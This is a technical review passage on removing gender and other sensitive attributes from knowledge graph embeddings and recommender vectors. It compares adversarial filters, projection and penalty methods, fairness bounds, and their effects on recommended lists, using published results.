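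KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The penalty changes only the person's vector. For religion, ethnicity and nationality, it pushes the 30 most common values towards equal probability.

In the toy embedding with male at (1, 0) and female at (−1, 0), Tom's vector is (0.5, 0). If the gender relation adds nothing, he scores 0.5 for male and −0.5 for female, which gives a 73% probability of male and a divergence of 0.12. Moving both Tom and Ann to (0, 0) reduces the divergence to zero. Each then scores 0.5 for banker and 0.4 for nurse. Gender no longer affects the prediction, but a program that fills in the most likely profession would now record both as bankers.

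A model that cannot use gender or religion will struggle to predict who is a nun. Fisher and colleagues therefore train an "attribute vector" for each value, such as female or Catholic, and add it to the person's vector only for approved predictions. The model can then use religion to predict that someone is a nun, but not that someone is a banker. For Freebase, the team approved 60 relations and 128 professions by hand. Wikidata has about 12,000 professions, so they used rules to approve 1,411 of them, partly by searching job descriptions for words such as "religious" and "divine".

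The table compares this method with ordinary TransE and with Bose and Hamilton's filters. Accuracy is the average of 1/rank for the correct entity, excluding facts about the sensitive attributes.

| Graph | Method | Accuracy | Gender guessed correctly | Most common gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Freebase extract | Ordinary TransE | 0.680 | 99.0% | 76.7% |
| Small Freebase extract | Filters | 0.426 | 93.4% | 76.7% |
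| Small Freebase extract | Even split, attribute vectors | 0.679 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Large Freebase extract | Ordinary TransE | 0.684 | 99.0% | 77.8% |
| Large Freebase extract | Even split, attribute vectors | 0.684 | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| Wikidata | Ordinary TransE | 0.493 | 99.8% | 77.7% |
| Wikidata | Even split, attribute vectors | 0.495 | 97.9% | 77.7% |

The method barely reduced accuracy, partly because the attribute vectors restored some of what the penalty removed. Without those vectors, accuracy was 0.671 on the small Freebase extract and 0.485 on Wikidata.

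The comparison puts the filters at a disadvantage, because Fisher and colleagues ran them with a weight of 10 to protect accuracy, whereas Bose and Hamilton normally used 1,000. The low weight may be why so much information about gender survived. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to the averaging, because the filters for religion, ethnicity and nationality can reintroduce information about gender. Averaging cannot be the main reason here, since the classifier was right 93.3% of the time even with the gender filter alone.

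They also found that the filters multiplied training time by about eight, from 68 to 533 seconds per pass through the data, while their own method took 89 seconds. These times come from a desktop processor, and the ratio might be smaller on hardware designed for neural networks. Their method also needs a suitable weight w for each graph and attribute, and they had to train a new model for every weight they tried.

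On Wikidata, the method hardly hid gender. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* suggests that related information in the vectors caused the failure, but a simpler explanation is that the weight was too low. Fisher and colleagues chose their weights on the small Freebase extract. With the same weights on the large extract, gender could still be guessed 97.9% of the time, and raising the weight for gender from 1 to 100 reduced this to 78.8%. Because of the computation required, they did not repeat the Wikidata run with higher weights.

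### Removing gender after training

A company with a finished embedding may not want to retrain it. Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, designed a filter for this situation, called FAN (Filtering Adversarial Network). It also competes with an adversary that guesses gender, but it doesn't need the original triples. Instead of checking that predictions stay accurate, the training keeps each filtered vector F(h) close to the original vector h by minimising

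L = λ × |F(h) − h|² − adversary's error

The team tested FAN on about 200,000 DBpedia triples about people from the United States, using TransH and a related method, TransD. New classifiers guessed gender correctly 67% or 68% of the time before filtering and between 44% and 54% afterwards. An accuracy of 44% does not hide gender better than 50% would, because reversing the guesses would make them right 56% of the time. Accuracy in guessing occupations stayed close to 49% with TransH but fell from 49% to between 41% and 44% with TransD, although *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* reports that the filter did not affect it.

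Arduini and colleagues describe their study as work in progress, and they did not test link prediction with the filtered vectors. Even a small change to a vector can spoil predictions if the change is in a direction that strongly affects the score.

Guo and colleagues use a simpler method in *EXTRACT*. They find the direction b, of length 1, along which a logistic classifier separates women from men, and delete it from each viewer's vector u:

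u′ = u − (u · b) b

For example, if u is (3, 1) and b is (0.6, 0.8), then u · b is 2.6 and u′ is (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to b. They repeated the process ten times because other directions may still reveal gender. They also tried retraining the embedding with a penalty on the distance between the average vectors of men and women. The table shows the results for MovieLens 1M.

| Vectors | RMSE | Gender guessed correctly |
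|---|---|---|
| Untrained random | 1.26 | 50% |
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 73% |
| After projection | 0.93 | 54% |
| Penalty, weight 50 | 0.96 | 66% |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Penalty, weight 150 | 0.96 | 58% |

Projection raised the prediction error (RMSE) by 0.05 stars, which erased about 13% of the trained vectors' advantage over random ones. The penalty raised the error more and hid less of the sensitive information. Projection raised the error more when removing age, to 1.01, which erased about a third of the advantage. The classifier could still tell viewers over 50 from younger ones 62% of the time, down from 72%.

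Removing sensitive information may damage rankings more than rating errors indicate. In their experiment on scientific papers, Guo and colleagues hid where each paper had appeared by moving the average vector for every conference to the same point. The share of correct answers ranked in the top ten for link prediction fell from 29% to 21%.

Moving group averages has another drawback if a service does it to viewers. Suppose a woman and a man have given identical ratings and have the same vector. Projection changes both vectors in the same way, but moving the two groups to a common average shifts her vector in one direction and his in another, so they get different recommendations because of their gender. The service also needs to know everyone's gender to do this, which someone who pressed the button is unlikely to expect. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) builds this kind of shift into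 a graph neural network and applies it each time the network combines information from neighbouring entities.

### What a stronger classifier could find

The independence argument requires a vector from which no classifier could guess gender, but an experiment can show only that particular classifiers failed. Chen, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Post-Training Fairness Control*, prove a result that connects the two. They show that the gap between men's and women's average scores cannot exceed the best value an adversary could achieve on its objective. As printed, this bound says nothing, because that value is always at least 1 and the gap is never more than 1. However, their proof also supports a tighter bound with 1 subtracted. With equal numbers of men and women, it becomes

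gap ≤ 2 × accuracy of the best possible classifier − 1

If the decision to recommend a film depends only on the vector, the same bound applies to the difference between the shares of men and women who are recommended it. If 54% were the best possible accuracy for the projected vectors in *EXTRACT*, the shares could differ by at most 8 percentage points. The service could still recommend a film to 10% of women and 2% of men. But 54% is the accuracy of a logistic classifier, and a more flexible classifier might be more accurate.

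Suppose each user's vector is a single number, with half the women at −1, half at 1 and all the men at 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression can't use the number to predict gender. A classifier that squares the number first is right every time. The recommendations can also differ by gender. If a film's score equals the user's number and the service recommends films that score above 0.5, half the women get the recommendation and none of the men do.

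Kariotakis and Konar prove bounds on the parity gap that depend on both the distance between the group averages and the spread of the vectors within each group, so their method can also penalise the spread. On three citation graphs, equalising the averages alone reduced the gap in link prediction from 0.014–0.081 to 0.003 or less, and lowered AUC by 0.010 to 0.015. This gap compares links within a group with links between groups. Films have no gender, so the result does not directly apply to links between viewers and films.

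In the large Freebase extract, a simple test missed information about gender that remained in the vectors. Using their original weights, Fisher and colleagues reduced the difference between the model's scores for a person's correct and incorrect gender by 80%, from 2.25 to 0.44, but a neural network with one hidden layer still guessed gender correctly 97.9% of the time. Fisher and colleagues recommend testing the vectors with a function at least as powerful as any program that will use them. A recommender that only calculates dot products may be unable to use the remaining information, in which case the information would be a privacy risk but would not affect the recommendations.

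The choice of test users also matters. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, point out that most experiments test users who were also in the training data. A system can learn to cancel out the gender of those users without learning to do so for anyone else. On users outside the training data, their best model still had an AUC of about 0.6 for both gender and age. The attacker's data matters too. *LEGO* (2025), a method for removing several attributes at once, assumes an attacker who sees the user vectors but trains on a substitute dataset. An attacker with the service's own data might guess the attributes more accurately.

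### From vectors to lists

None of the main debiasing studies on knowledge graph embeddings examined the recommended lists. Arduini and colleagues examined only the vectors. Guo and colleagues also measured rating errors, and Fisher and colleagues measured how well the model predicted missing facts. Bose and Hamilton came closest by comparing the average ratings predicted for men and women for each film, and they found that the filters greatly reduced the difference. But two groups can have the same average and still get different lists, as in the example with women at −1 and 1. A model that predicted the same rating from everyone would also score perfectly on this measure.

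Vassøy and colleagues tested the connection directly, using MovieLens 1M and recommenders without a knowledge graph. Each recommender compresses the list of films a user has watched into a vector, then uses it to score other films. They varied the strength of the debiasing and tried to guess users' gender and age from both the vectors and the top 40 recommended films.

Debiasing the vectors made the lists more alike. When the AUC for the vectors reached about 0.6, the AUC for the lists was already close to 0.5, so further debiasing would probably have reduced accuracy without making the lists more equal. But methods with the same AUC for their vectors could produce lists that revealed different amounts about the user. So a test on the vectors can put an upper limit on how much gender might affect the lists, but it is a poor way to choose between methods.

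Some of the lists may have looked neutral because the test was weak. On artificial data where a simple average would have achieved an AUC of about 0.6, the team's neural classifier often did no better than chance. The team also used a simpler test, based on the proportion of women among each recommended film's past viewers, which worked better when men's and women's tastes were similar.

A list also depends on which films the user has already watched, because recommenders usually leave those out. Suppose that 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have seen a popular film. A service that recommends it to everyone who hasn't seen it will show it to 20 men and 80 women. Vassøy and colleagues found this effect in artificial data, where a plain popularity list could show users more of the other group's favourites. The independence argument still holds for the scores here, since the film has the same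 score for everyone, but the lists depend on gender.

### Graph recommenders in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies of graph recommenders do measure the lists, but their graphs contain only links between users and items, with no facts about directors or genres. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) start with LightGCN and try to find the links that make its recommendations depend on gender. Their method, FairDDA, compares a model trained for accuracy with a debiased one. If a film the user has watched scores relatively lower in the debiased model, FairDDA becomes more likely to drop the link between that user and the film during training. It also penalises any statistical dependence between the user vectors and vectors trained to predict gender.

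The table shows results for top-ten lists on MovieLens 1M. The parity gap measures how much the mix of films recommended to men differs from the mix recommended to women, and is 0 when the two match. The last column shows the same gap for correct recommendations only.

| Method | NDCG | Parity gap | Gap in correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.202 | 0.292 | 0.361 |
| Bose and Hamilton's adversary | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.269 |
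| FairGo | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.338 |
| FairCoRe | 0.214 | 0.123 | 0.198 |
| FairDDA | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.183 |

Bose and Hamilton's adversary nearly halved the parity gap and lowered NDCG by about 3%, which is good evidence that hiding gender in the vectors can change the lists. FairGo, another adversarial method, reduced the gap by only 7%. Yet in the published results that Guo and colleagues collected, FairGo hid gender in the vectors slightly better than Bose and Hamilton's adversary (0.50 against 0.53). The two comparisons used different base models, so FairGo may have worked less well with LightGCN. Still, they are another reason not to judge the fairness of the lists by how well the vectors hide gender.

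FairDDA's penalty on gender information makes its recommendations more equal but less accurate. When Xu and colleagues turned the penalty on, the parity gap fell from 0.246 to 0.118, but NDCG also fell from 0.216 to 0.214 and recall from 17.4% to 16.0%. This loss doesn't show in the comparison with LightGCN, where FairDDA seems both more equal and more accurate, because other parts of the system raise accuracy by more than the penalty lowers it.

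The results for occupation are doubtful. The gaps for LightGCN are identical to those for gender, although comparing 21 occupations should give different figures from comparing men with women. The paper may have repeated the gender figures by mistake, in which case the results don't show how much the debiasing methods improved on LightGCN for occupation.

Chen and colleagues designed Cofair to let a company adjust the balance between accuracy and equality without retraining. It trains five settings at once, with a shared network for general tastes and a small additional network for each setting. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the parity gap fell by 30%, from 0.271 to 0.189, and accuracy, measured by NDCG, fell by 5%, from 0.2015 to 0.1913. Most of the loss in accuracy came in the last step, as the fourth setting had already reduced the gap by 25% and lowered NDCG by only 1.4%.

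Researchers have also applied projection to recommenders built on language models. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) reports that its method reduced leakage gaps for gender and age on MovieLens 1M from about 20% to below 2%. Accuracy also improved, and in one test the share of correct first recommendations rose from 16.4% to 36.9%. Most of this improvement probably came from the trained components that the method adds to the model, rather than from hiding gender.

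### Equal lists and good recommendations

Giving every user the same scores satisfies independence, but the popularity list in Popov's comparison did this and still had lower recall for women than for men. Hiding gender can also make recommendations poor for everyone. In the same comparison, the recommender trained to hide gender had about half the recall of a simple method based on similar ratings.

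Neither Xu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report accuracy separately for men and women, so their newer list-based results leave this question open. The gap in correct recommendations measures the difference in which films each group gets, not how many of the recommendations are right.

The rating experiments have the same limitation. If both groups started with an RMSE of 0.88 and all the error added by projection in *EXTRACT* fell on women, who gave about a quarter of the ratings, women's RMSE would rise to about 1.07. Nothing suggests that the split was this extreme, but it would produce the same published average.

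*Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) cites Yao and Huang's argument that demographic parity is often an inappropriate goal for recommendations because preferences vary with gender. They proposed comparing prediction errors instead, for example by checking whether a system underestimates one group's ratings more than the other's. By that standard, deleting the part of a vector related to gender could make a recommender less fair if that part helps predict what women like.

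Vassøy and colleagues suggest that the right goal depends on how much one trusts the data. In a job recommender, past records may exaggerate the differences between men's and women's interests, which is a reason to remove those differences. Where differences in preferences have stayed fairly stable, it may be better to make the system work equally well for each group. Film ratings record what people said they enjoyed, so they give less reason for distrust than records of who held which job.

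Filtering people's vectors also leaves the rest of the embedding unchanged. With dot-product TransE, the nudge metric does not depend on people's vectors, so filtering them after training would not change how "male" banker scores, even if nobody could guess a person's gender from the filtered vectors.

If gaps in a graph push films directed by women down the rankings, hiding the viewer's gender will not move them back up. It may only make men and women equally unlikely to see them. FairGo filters both user and item vectors, but it does this to hide the user's attributes, not the director's. A recommender that only compares films with one another has no user vectors to filter, so any debiasing would have to change the film vectors, the graph or the final list.
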